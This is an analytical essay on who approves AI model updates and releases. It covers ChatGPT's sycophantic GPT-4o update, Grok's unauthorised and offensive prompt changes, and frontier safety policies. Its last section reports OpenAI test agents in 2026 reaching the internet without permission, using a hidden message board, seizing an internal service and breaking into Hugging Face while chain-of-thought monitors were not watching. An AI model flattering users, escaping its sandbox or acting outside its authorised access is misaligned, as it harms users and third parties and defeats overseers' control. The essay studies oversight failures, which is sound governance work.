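Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. His engineers wanted to improve the model's memory, its skill at science and coding, and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They also changed how they trained it. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several signals, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check.

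The automated tests generally looked good, and a version known inside OpenAI as HH did best in the user trial. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The trial could hardly have caught HH's sycophancy, because it measured what people liked and people like flattery. Testing HH on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

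The expert testers did notice something. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps that discussion never reached the formal test results. If so, whoever approved the update may have read "feels slightly off" when the testers had a much more definite complaint.

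OpenAI then had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' doubts. It writes that "we decided to launch" because users in the trial had liked the model, and it now calls this the wrong decision. It does not say who decided. Turley was in charge of the update, and Altman announced it on X as an improvement to both "intelligence and personality", so he knew about it by the day of release. It is unclear whether he had heard of the testers' doubts.

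In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. A leader who remembered those emails and heard the testers' complaint might have connected the two. That is probably the best argument for showing Altman the complaint, since he might well have launched too on the test results alone.

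The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the complaints were clear enough that staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altman said on Tuesday that free users had the previous version back and paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). Most users therefore had HH for about four days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

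The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman acknowledged this when he complained on X about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lacked improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These crises can't all have happened during the four days when HH was live, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But the cases suggest that a chatbot's unhealthy personality can matter as much as the dangers for which OpenAI reserved its strictest tests.

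### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised better training and more testing by users. Its second, published three days after the rollback, also changed the rules for approval. OpenAI wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. Problems such as deception or an unreliable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy, an early trial for volunteers, and public notice of even subtle updates.

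These rules changed what could stop an update, but OpenAI did not say who had to give the new approval. The same product managers could still weigh the same doubts against the same figures. They also still had a reason to care about the figures, because in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

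The new tests seem to have lasted. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it reported that its standard checks before release now covered delusions, mania and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users. The promise that testers' doubts can stop a launch is harder to check, because outsiders can see little of a launch that never happens.

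### Grok's system prompt

OpenAI's testers could try HH before the public did, but at xAI in February 2025, one employee changed Grok's system prompt without asking anyone. The employee added a line instructing Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help (Fortune, 2025). Users found the line because Grok would show them its instructions, and xAI removed it.

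At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had circumvented the company's existing review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, and VentureBeat notes that the company did not explain how the change got past the review. So xAI required someone else to check prompt changes, but at least one person could change the live system without that check.

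xAI announced three controls. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers day and night.

The July failure came less than two months later. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI deliberately told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*). In the same new prompt, xAI told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into a user's house and assault him.

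xAI blamed a different change. In its account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to surrounding code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July accidentally switched some old instructions back on. xAI tested which lines did the damage and found three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging. When the post was hateful, Grok matched that too. The faulty update was live for 16 hours.

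The old lines may well have caused most of the harm, but the line xAI deliberately added pushed Grok in the same direction, so the two explanations are compatible. xAI released the deliberate change with its owner's enthusiastic support, but apparently released the accidental one without anyone realising that it affected Grok's instructions. A review limited to prompt edits would have missed the accidental change, because the engineers were editing something else.

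Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told lawmakers in August that the company ran "extensive evaluations" before any update and that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported. She promised more tests before release. Her claims about the evaluations and the bug could both be true if the evaluations covered changes to the model but not to the code around it. Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) rightly asks what tests xAI completes before it releases an update and whether it followed a different process in May.

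### Did xAI's controls last?

xAI had promised to publish its prompts, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history was missing the line about political correctness that xAI blamed in July. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended automating the process. Publication did let outsiders read and criticise the deliberate change over the holiday weekend, but it didn't show them instructions that xAI itself had forgotten were there.

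The promised monitoring did not prevent a long failure either. xAI says it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once, but Grok kept posting until the afternoon or evening. If the round-the-clock team existed by then, it evidently lacked the authority to switch Grok off quickly or was slow to use that authority.

Even so, xAI was more open about its prompts than most of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their most capable systems. Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes to them, though it left out descriptions of the tools Claude could use. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders catch a bad change after it goes live, but it doesn't replace having someone check the change beforehand.

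Grok did not lack Musk's attention. According to Maginative (2025), he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, and he blamed the underlying model. Few chief executives work so directly on the text of an update. But a second engineer assigned to check every change will find it hard to reject one from the owner, so a rule against unreviewed edits protects users only if it covers him too.

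### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

A company can also put an entirely new model in a lower grade. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to outside developers in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanied its models. According to *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, the company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a report. That same month, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a full report, and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results of their tests for severe harm.

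The distinction makes sense for severe harm. If a stronger model has proved unable to help much with a bioweapon, a weaker one is unlikely to do better. However, a safety report also covers how easily people can trick a model and how it behaves in ordinary use, and a weaker model can be worse at both. Independent researchers tested GPT-4.1 and suggested that it might behave worse than GPT-4o. Some of their results came from versions they had trained further on insecure code, so those results are weaker evidence about the model OpenAI sold.

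Developers also had a practical objection. The security firm SplxAI found that instructions written for the older model did not carry over safely to GPT-4.1, and its staff needed four to five hours to write a good set for the new model. Its researchers told CyberScoop that what it takes to keep a system safe changes every time an organisation changes its model. A customer without security experts would probably reuse the old instructions, and without a safety report it had less warning of the risk.

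In May, GPT-4.1 also reached a much larger audience. OpenAI had meant to offer it only to developers, but its researcher Michelle Pokrass explained that "you all wanted it in chatgpt". Paying users got GPT-4.1, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini became the default small model for everyone, including free users. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) reports that, at about the same time, OpenAI opened a website with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. Developers had already been using GPT-4.1 for a month. It scored 0.96 out of 1 at resisting tricks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of the same ability, where o3 and GPT-4o mini did better, according to VentureBeat (2025).

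### Size of change or possible effect

Each of these decisions depended on how big the company thought the change was. Lim stressed that xAI had not changed Grok's underlying model or its training. That was accurate, but Grok still abused people. A company could instead grade a change by how it might affect people.

Suppose Larch's customers complain that the assistant is long-winded. An engineer adds one sentence to its instructions: "Leave out safety warnings unless the user asks for them." In the same week, another team completely retrains the model that sorts Larch's incoming sales emails. If Larch grades updates by size, the chief executive reviews the retrained email model, while the new sentence goes live by lunchtime after a colleague glances at it. Grading by possible effect would send the new sentence to the chief executive instead, because someone who doesn't see a safety warning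 could lose a hand.

Grading by effect is better here, but it works only if someone foresees the effect. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle", so its staff would have given the update a low grade under either rule.

As with ChatGPT's launch, a rule based on known facts would work better. An update could go to a senior leader if it reaches most users by default and either changes what the model's training rewards or leaves an expert tester with an unresolved objection. The GPT-4o update met all three conditions. Even if a leader reviewed every major update, five a year at four hours each would take 20 hours, about a third of one working week for the chief executives Porter and Nohria followed. Changes to instructions are too frequent for senior review, but a second engineer can check most of them in minutes, provided the software blocks any change that engineer hasn't approved.

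### Fixes that can't wait

The usual argument against reviewing every update is that it would delay repairs, including safety repairs. OpenAI's staff reduced ChatGPT's flattery on a Sunday night by editing the system prompt, and making them wait for a meeting would have been absurd. When Grok 4 was found to search for Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI changed the prompt and published the new text, as Willison records.

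A rough calculation supports releasing an urgent fix before senior review. Suppose Larch's assistant gives ten dangerous answers a day, and an engineer writes a fix in an hour. Waiting two days for a senior review would allow 20 more dangerous answers. Larch could instead release the fix at once and review it two days later. Even if one such fix in 20 caused a new problem as bad as the old one, that would add only one dangerous answer on average. Waiting would make sense only if the new problem were far more harmful than the original.

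This argument applies only where a fault is already doing harm. The April update and Grok's new holiday instructions were both meant as improvements, and delaying them a few days would have harmed users very little. Since almost any change can be called a fix, a company should list which ones may go out before senior review. Switching off a feature, adding a restriction and restoring an earlier version are sensible candidates, with a senior review a day or two afterwards. OpenAI's return to GG would have qualified, and the later review could have checked whether GG also flattered users.

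## Who gives final approval at the leading companies today?

OpenAI's account of the flattering update to ChatGPT says only that "we decided to launch". For releases that could cause severe harm, the company's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft and xAI also have frontier safety policies, but several leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

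A policy may guarantee only a senior signature, meaning that a top executive or the board formally approves the release. An executive can sign in a minute without reading anything, so a signature can fall well short of the four tests of senior scrutiny. None of the six policies clearly guarantees senior scrutiny. OpenAI's and Microsoft's do not guarantee even a senior signature, because their executives may delegate the decision.

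### Six policies side by side

OpenAI's April 2025 policy still seems to have been in force in late 2026. The other companies may have revised their policies since the dates in the table. A dash means there seems to be no clear public rule on that point.

| Policy | Who assesses | Who advises | Who decides | May they delegate? | Who can reverse it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
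| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive | Yes, to anyone | Board of directors | Reports to the group, its decision and its reasoning |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Safety staff | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance | Unclear for a single release | Unclear | Unclear, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports | A Risk Report every three to six months |
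| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety staff | — | An internal governance body | — | — | A written safety argument |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | Senior decision-makers | — | — | A risk assessment |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who test the model | Staff who write a recommendation | Executive officers | Yes | — | Test results and the recommendation |
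| xAI, August 2025 | Staff, using numerical limits | — | — | — | — | — |

Comparisons of company policies go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute made one in November 2025, when the current version of OpenAI's policy was already in force but Anthropic still used version 2.2 of its own. Anthropic rewrote its policy three months later, so the comparison is not a reliable source on who approves a release there now.

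### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

The Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach one of OpenAI's danger thresholds, unless an earlier safeguards report already deals with the risk. OpenAI lists some examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- an agent far more capable than earlier ones, even if only employees will use it
- a major change to how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights
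- an update that turns out to be unexpectedly powerful

If a model stayed below "High", the lower of the two thresholds, smaller models made from it usually need no extra safety measures. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. This seems to be the only question about a particular release on which the group makes the final decision.

Staff then run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. After reading the report, the group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

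The group has to use its judgement because a score can mislead. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use it. Suppose staff choose 70% as the warning score on a test of laboratory skills, and a new model gets 66%. The group may decide that nothing more needs doing, but with better tools the same model might score 74% six months later.

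If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. It should also include any notable limitations of the information. A doubt like the one Larch's tester had about the three bad trials would belong there.

The group can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Recommending against release outright is not a listed option, although demanding stronger safeguards amounts to the same thing until those safeguards are built. Under the framework, the group should also keep its demands as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, since a group that asked for too much would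 soon be ignored, but it makes a small fix easier to propose than a long delay.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or his designate, who makes the go/no-go decision. The framework forbids releasing a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the chief executive can't openly approve a model that lacks adequate safeguards. But he also has the final say on whether the safeguards are adequate, so if he disagrees with the group, he can stay within the rule by judging the evidence differently.

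The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it. The framework does not require either to approve a release beforehand.

### A group the chief executive appoints

OpenAI calls the Safety Advisory Group a cross-functional group of company leaders, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes its members as internal safety leaders. The chief executive, or his designate, appoints them to renewable one-year terms. He also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

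OpenAI says it keeps the terms short to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. A member who has approved the last eight models may well no longer examine the ninth closely. However, annual appointments mean that someone who objects to a release in March may need reappointment by the person she annoyed. He could choose someone else in December without having to dismiss her or explain why.

The framework sets no voting rule, so in a group of seven, the chair could recommend release even if four members wanted another month of tests. The group must send the chief executive a rationale with its recommendation, but the framework doesn't require it to report how its members divided.

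The chief executive can also decide without the group. The framework states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and explains that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by never finishing its review. A group that could delay a release forever would have a veto that nobody had given it. The framework also has a fast track for severe risks that develop suddenly, when waiting for a full review could itself be dangerous.

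The rule goes much further than the problem requires, though, because it lets the chief executive decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group at all. OpenAI could instead have given the group a deadline, say three weeks from receiving both reports, after which he could go ahead. Murati testified that Altman cited a legal opinion when he told her that a model could skip the Deployment Safety Board. Under the present framework, a chief executive would not need one to decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

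The group also relies on the people who write its reports, including OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed severe risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The framework gives no named team a fixed place in the procedure, so OpenAI could reorganise its testers without changing the written rules, even if the reports became worse as a result.

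### The person designated

The framework doesn't limit whom the chief executive may designate. It doesn't require the person to be a top executive, to know anything about safety, or to be independent of the team that wants the release. It also doesn't require OpenAI to publish the person's name.

At Larch, the chief executive could adopt the same rule and designate the product manager who proposed the 14 April release date to give final approval. The manager would receive the safety group's recommendation, accept the remaining risk and approve the release on time. Larch would have followed its policy, but no senior leader would have seen the three bad trials.

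A chief executive has good reason to delegate if she is ill or has a conflict of interest, and Aghion and Tirole's general argument for delegation also applies here. But that argument is weakest where a mistake could do enormous harm, and the framework was written only for such cases.

The most useful limit on who can be designated would probably be to bar anyone responsible for the release date or the product's sales. OpenAI could also restrict the choice to its top executives, so that a senior person would still sign off on a delegated decision. Publishing the decision-maker's name with the decision would take almost no effort and would show outsiders whether it had been delegated.

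Even when the chief executive decides personally, the framework doesn't guarantee that he sees the evidence. Staff send the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report to the group, which sends him its recommendation, the applicable risks and its rationale. He can surely ask for both reports, but he can also approve a release based on the group's conclusion. A rationale is better than a status update saying only that safety is on track, because he can question the reasoning, but he still depends on what the group chose to include.

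OpenAI's promises about record-keeping have a similar gap. The company promises to document the reports that go to the group, as well as the group's decision and reasoning. For major releases, it also promises to publish its reasoning for deploying. Neither promise requires the person who made the final decision to explain it in writing. If the chief executive overrode the group, the internal file would contain the group's reasoning and perhaps nothing from him about his own.

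Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who hears that the group has approved a model could check by requesting the summary, much as Toner did when she asked for the Deployment Safety Board's papers. But the employee would have to know that the release was coming, and some of OpenAI's safety staff reportedly didn't know about ChatGPT before its release.

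### Has OpenAI replaced the procedure?

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the aim as bringing safeguards together across training and release. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, used the stronger word "rewriting". OpenAI announced no change to who makes the go/no-go decision.

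The post does describe a new rule about who may stop a model during training and testing. When automatic monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a "hold until approved" rule with a deadline, and it lets staff act without first finding an executive. An equivalent rule for releases would have postponed Larch's launch as soon as the tester said he didn't know what his finding meant.

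OpenAI kept using the old framework in the meantime, linking to the April 2025 version on 1 September when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life. In that process, determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's committee. This wording is looser than the framework, which has the group review the reports for every covered release. It could be a hasty summary, or the group could have a smaller role. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by then, so the April 2025 text remains the best guide.

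The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is also relevant to approvals, but OpenAI (2026) said when publishing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer policy applies to much smaller disasters than the older one. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

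However, OpenAI refers readers back to the older framework for the details of who approves a release. The newer one adds that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved", but doesn't name who approves it. It also gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union, oversight of these risks for European purposes. Oversight could mean a close review before each release or a presentation once a year.

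### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and had issued three revisions by the end of May, according to its public change log (Anthropic, 2026). The parties relevant to release approval are the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

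The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who makes sure it follows the policy. From October 2024 until the rewrite, the chief executive and this officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust. The directors didn't have to approve a release, but they would learn about it beforehand, whereas Toner says she did not know about ChatGPT before its release.

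That arrangement came closer to senior scrutiny than OpenAI's does, because two specific people had to agree and directors received the evidence while they could still object. Its weakness was that the two might agree too easily. In October 2024 the officer's post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also Anthropic's chief science officer. He is senior enough to argue with the chief executive as a near equal, but he also leads some of the research whose results he has to judge.

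It is harder to establish who makes the decision under version 3. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that the Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees compliance. They don't say whether he and the chief executive still approve each release together, and Anthropic's log of changes doesn't make this clear either. Version 3.1 clarified that "we" remain free to pause development whenever "we" think it appropriate, but not who at Anthropic makes that decision.

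Overseeing compliance is also a different job from judging risk. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, including where it had fallen short. One set of tests finished three days late, some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and others were not designed to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. An officer can find every lapse of this kind and still have no say in whether a model that passed all its tests on time is too dangerous to release.

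### Reports on a calendar

The main new document in version 3 is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, and internal ones that could add significant risk. It assesses the overall risk and explains why Anthropic decided to keep developing and releasing its models. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier AI company explains such decisions in a structured way, and OpenAI's framework has no close equivalent to the report.

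The timing of Anthropic's Risk Reports limits their use as a check on a particular release. Suppose the company publishes a report on 1 March and releases a new model on 20 March. The next full report might not appear until the end of August, when customers would have had the model for five months. Anthropic can issue updates on individual models between reports, and version 3.3 revised how it does so, which presumably narrows the gap. An executive who wants to stop the release still needs the evidence before 20 March.

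Risk Reports follow a calendar rather than each product's launch, so their writers have less reason to hurry to meet a release date. They can also consider several models together, which matters because ten releases might each add an acceptable risk but together create one that nobody would have approved.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic employees with ordinary clearance receive the reports without the redactions made for the public, and can flag possible violations anonymously. An outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Since version 3.2, the trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

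Under these arrangements, many people can notice a bad decision, but none of them has the power to prevent it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic should require board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability, which they think would be a relatively small burden. Their suggestion implies that the board has no such general duty now.

### Approval when a competitor takes more risk

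Anthropic's board and trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the company's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that the company's model adds to a world in which other companies' models already exist.

Arguments about marginal risk can be sound, but they are easy to abuse. Suppose a competitor's model has raised the yearly chance of some disaster from 1% to 3%. A second company calculates that releasing a similar model would raise it only to 3.3%, because most people who want to misuse such a model can already do so. That increase looks small beside the competitor's. But if five more companies reason the same way, the chance reaches 4.8%, and each of them will feel responsible for only a small part of it.

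This argument usually comes from people who want to release something, so a board is well placed to question it. Anthropic's policy requires the directors and trustees, not only an executive, to approve a report containing the risk assessment and the reasoning, so they can read the evidence if they choose to. It is less clear whether they must approve the report before the release it justifies.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and assess that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI doesn't require board approval, so the chief executive or his designate presumably makes the final decision,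 as in the ordinary procedure. The public admission is a deterrent because the company would have to explain itself to customers and journalists, but a board with the power of approval could stop the change before it happened.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The final step in Microsoft's 2025 policy resembles OpenAI's. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release a model. Staff must first give them test results from before and after safeguards were added, and a recommendation arguing that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the benefits outweigh it. This gives the decision-maker more of the evidence than OpenAI's procedure requires, but if the officers delegate the decision, the evidence goes to their delegates instead.

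Google DeepMind's policy allows general release of a model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds only after an internal governance body finds the written safety argument adequate. But the policy lets the company choose the body, and outsiders can't tell whether a given model went to Google's most senior executives or to a committee several levels below them. A committee may be better than an executive at reading safety arguments, but using one makes it hard to say afterwards which person accepted the risk.

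Under Meta's 2025 policy, senior decision-makers decide whether to release a model after research and product teams have assessed its risk. This comes closer to guaranteeing senior approval than OpenAI's rule does, though at a company of Meta's size "senior" could mean the chief executive or any of a few hundred other people. They are not supposed to release a model that Meta classes as high-risk, and Meta is supposed to stop developing one that it classes as critical. Classifying the model is therefore the most important decision, as choosing which models to review was at OpenAI.

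xAI relies more on numbers. Its 2025 policy sets limits such as answering fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about dangerous subjects, and being dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether a model lies under pressure. It also plans to make particular employees responsible for particular risks. Numerical limits are hard to argue with on the night before a launch, which is a real strength, but somebody still has to choose the tests and the limits. A model that lied in 49% of trials would pass the second one. The policy doesn't clearly identify who could hold back a model that had passed every test and still seemed unsafe.

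### What a guarantee of scrutiny would require

OpenAI could turn its procedure into a guarantee with a few additions. The chief executive, or another top executive without responsibility for sales or the release date, would receive the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the group's objections, including those of a minority, at least a week before deciding. The executive would then write and sign a one-page explanation of the decision, and the board would get a copy before the release.

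This need not take much time. Suppose OpenAI has 12 covered releases a year, and each takes an executive six hours to read about, discuss and explain. That is 72 hours a year, not much more than one working week for the chief executives in Porter and Nohria's study. The week's notice would be a bigger drawback, because a competitor might release something in the meantime. In an emergency, the company could restrict or withdraw a model at once and write the page afterwards.

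No rule can make an executive think about what she has read, and a legal department could easily write the page for her. Requiring her to answer each unresolved objection would help. If she has to write, "The tester doesn't know why this happened, and I am releasing the model anyway because...", she will find it hard to finish the sentence without considering the problem. She may still give a bad reason, but the board will be able to read it while there is time to disagree.

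## How did senior leaders handle unsafe tests and delayed releases in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test, before there was a release to approve. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a chief executive who looked only at proposed releases would not have heard of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back models and delayed training that year. Their leaders explained those decisions in public but have said much less about who approved the tests.

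### Who approved the July test?

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype could hack. Staff ran both without the filters that block dangerous hacking in OpenAI's products, because they would learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refused to attack anything. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had left these safeguards off intentionally. This is a reasonable way to run such a test, but safety then depends mostly on how well staff isolate and monitor the test computers.

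OpenAI does not appear to have said who decided that these precautions were enough. In a technical report published on 26 August, it described the testing as "routine" and attributed decisions to the company as a whole. It is also unclear whether an executive or the Safety Advisory Group had looked at the conditions beforehand. On 10 August Greg Casar, a member of Congress, had asked how OpenAI classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had classified them and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. On 2 September Casar (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI's reply had not answered these questions.

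An executive may have approved everything, but the word "routine" suggests that operational staff handled it, much as calling ChatGPT a "research preview" marked it as a matter for researchers. The framework covers some agents that only employees use, so the prototype may have needed a review, depending on the classification Casar asked about.

OpenAI already had software that scans a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working) for signs of trouble. The software monitored many training runs and most of the company's internal coding, but not these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

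His explanation points to a planning mistake. Staff chose precautions based on what they already believed the model could do, even though the test was meant to find that out. They should have prepared for the highest result anyone thought possible. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so it may be too optimistic.

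### Three warnings before the break-in

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI staff had noticed something wrong on at least three occasions before that.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not described a response |
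| 27 June | On-call staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and found agents using a message board | They advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |

Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's failure to take more drastic action "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That word would fit someone who knew about all three warnings and carried on, but it is not clear that anyone did. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July problem did not know that the message board existed, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company thought its repair had solved the problem. Each group seems to have responded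 sensibly enough to the part of the problem it knew about.

Staff may also have grown used to such behaviour. Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter to Altman cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company (Blumenthal, 2026). This is only one remark, but someone who has seen several harmless escapes will probably be less alarmed by the next one.

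The on-call staff could tell without an executive that the activity was strange, but they needed a rule that made stopping the test the normal response. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts now does this. Stopping a test is much easier than stopping a launch, because no customer is waiting for a test. Even a small chance of serious harm would have justified a short delay, as with Larch's launch.

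OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules left some doubt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) connects the missed warnings to whether companies' safeguards can keep up with their models, but they had at least as much to do with whether one group of staff told another what it knew.

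### When the leaders and the board heard

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July pointed OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and on 20 July they connected those agents to the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that this was a week after the break-in.

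OpenAI writes that teams reported regularly to its executives once it had identified the scope of the activity. It does not date the first report, but 20 July seems likely. In its 21 July statement, the company said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls and their effects. If those briefings had already begun, the directors heard about the break-in far sooner than they had heard about ChatGPT. On 9 September, Blumenthal asked exactly when the committee had learned of the break-in, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

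The Safety Advisory Group seems to have become involved later. On 28 July OpenAI said it would take the matter to the group and the committee under the Preparedness Framework after completing its own review. Establishing the facts before a formal review makes sense, but the group could have been more useful before the test, when it might have asked whether the monitors were on.

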